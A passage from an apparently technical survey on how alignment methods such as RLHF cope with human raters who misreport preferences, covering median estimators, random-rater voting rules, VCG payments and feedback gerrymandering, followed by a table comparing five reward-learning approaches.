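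Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a policy can adjust every feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for errors in the estimates. If three raters give a feature weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the third can raise the mean by claiming a weight of 5, but the median stays at 0.5. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

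$$\text{gain from lying}\;\lesssim\;\kappa\sqrt{\frac dn},\qquad \text{loss in average reward}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac dk}+\kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

Here $\kappa$ is small if the comparisons cover all the policies a lie might produce, and $\kappa^*$ is small if they cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first part of the loss but increase the second, so twice as many raters may each have to make four times as many comparisons. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If two raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and a third gives it +1, the mean is 0.27 but the median is −0.1. The guarantee relies on the median approaching the mean as raters are added, which may not happen when a few people care far more than the rest.

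In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine preferences, setting aside how to estimate them. One strategyproof rule settles each question separately by a vote. A special case answers each question as a randomly chosen rater would, which a single model can imitate by varying its answers. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their reports matter only when they are chosen. But this rule too can ignore strong preferences. In the college-admissions example, where 20% of users gained far more from grant information than the rest lost, it would show that information only 20% of the time.

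They prove that ordinary RLHF approaches this kind of rule if raters are perfectly consistent and the training questions match those the model later faces. This is compatible with the earlier example, because a rater who picks the same answer every time has no room to exaggerate. The result applies to a model that gives each answer as often as the fitted reward predicts, not to one trained to maximise that reward. In the worst case, choosing a rater at random can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. On real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the welfare loss was limited.

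Payments can also keep raters honest. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) finds that without payments, groups usually have a reason to misreport when a developer maximises total welfare. The standard solution, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, charges people for the harm their reports do to others. In the example with two raters, the first would pay 0.5 for making the one-sided answer win, more than the 0.25 they gain.

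Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) extend this to comparisons in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*. The most that anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of comparisons per person. They tested the method on a simulated electricity market, a setting that already involves payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for RLHF.

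Even when raters are honest, the result can be unfair, because whoever collects the feedback may have interests too. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) studies a collector who knows how people have judged before and steers the learned judgements by choosing who rates which item. The raters, the items and the number of ratings stay the same.

### Five approaches compared

The last column of the table assumes the typical use of each approach.

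| Approach | What is unknown | Who acts strategically | What is solved for | Does non-identifiability do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | The demonstrator's reward | Nobody | A reward that explains the behaviour | Little in the same environment if the behaviour is noisy; potentially a lot in a new one |
| RLHF | The raters' reward | Nobody in the standard version, though real raters may | A reward that explains the judgements, then a policy | Little for choosing between answers to one prompt; more if raters miss facts or differ in how much they care |
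| Assistance games | The human's reward, which only the human knows | Human and robot, towards the same goal | A policy for each player | Less, because the robot can allow for several rewards and keep learning; a lot if it has ruled out the true one |
| Inverse reward design | The reward the designer meant | Nobody | A probability for each possible reward, then a cautious plan | It makes the robot cautious, so it may miss good opportunities |
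| Incentive design | Often the agent's own reward | The principal, and the agent if it foresees later offers | A bonus that changes the agent's behaviour | Yes, because even the scale of the agent's reward affects how large the bonus must be |
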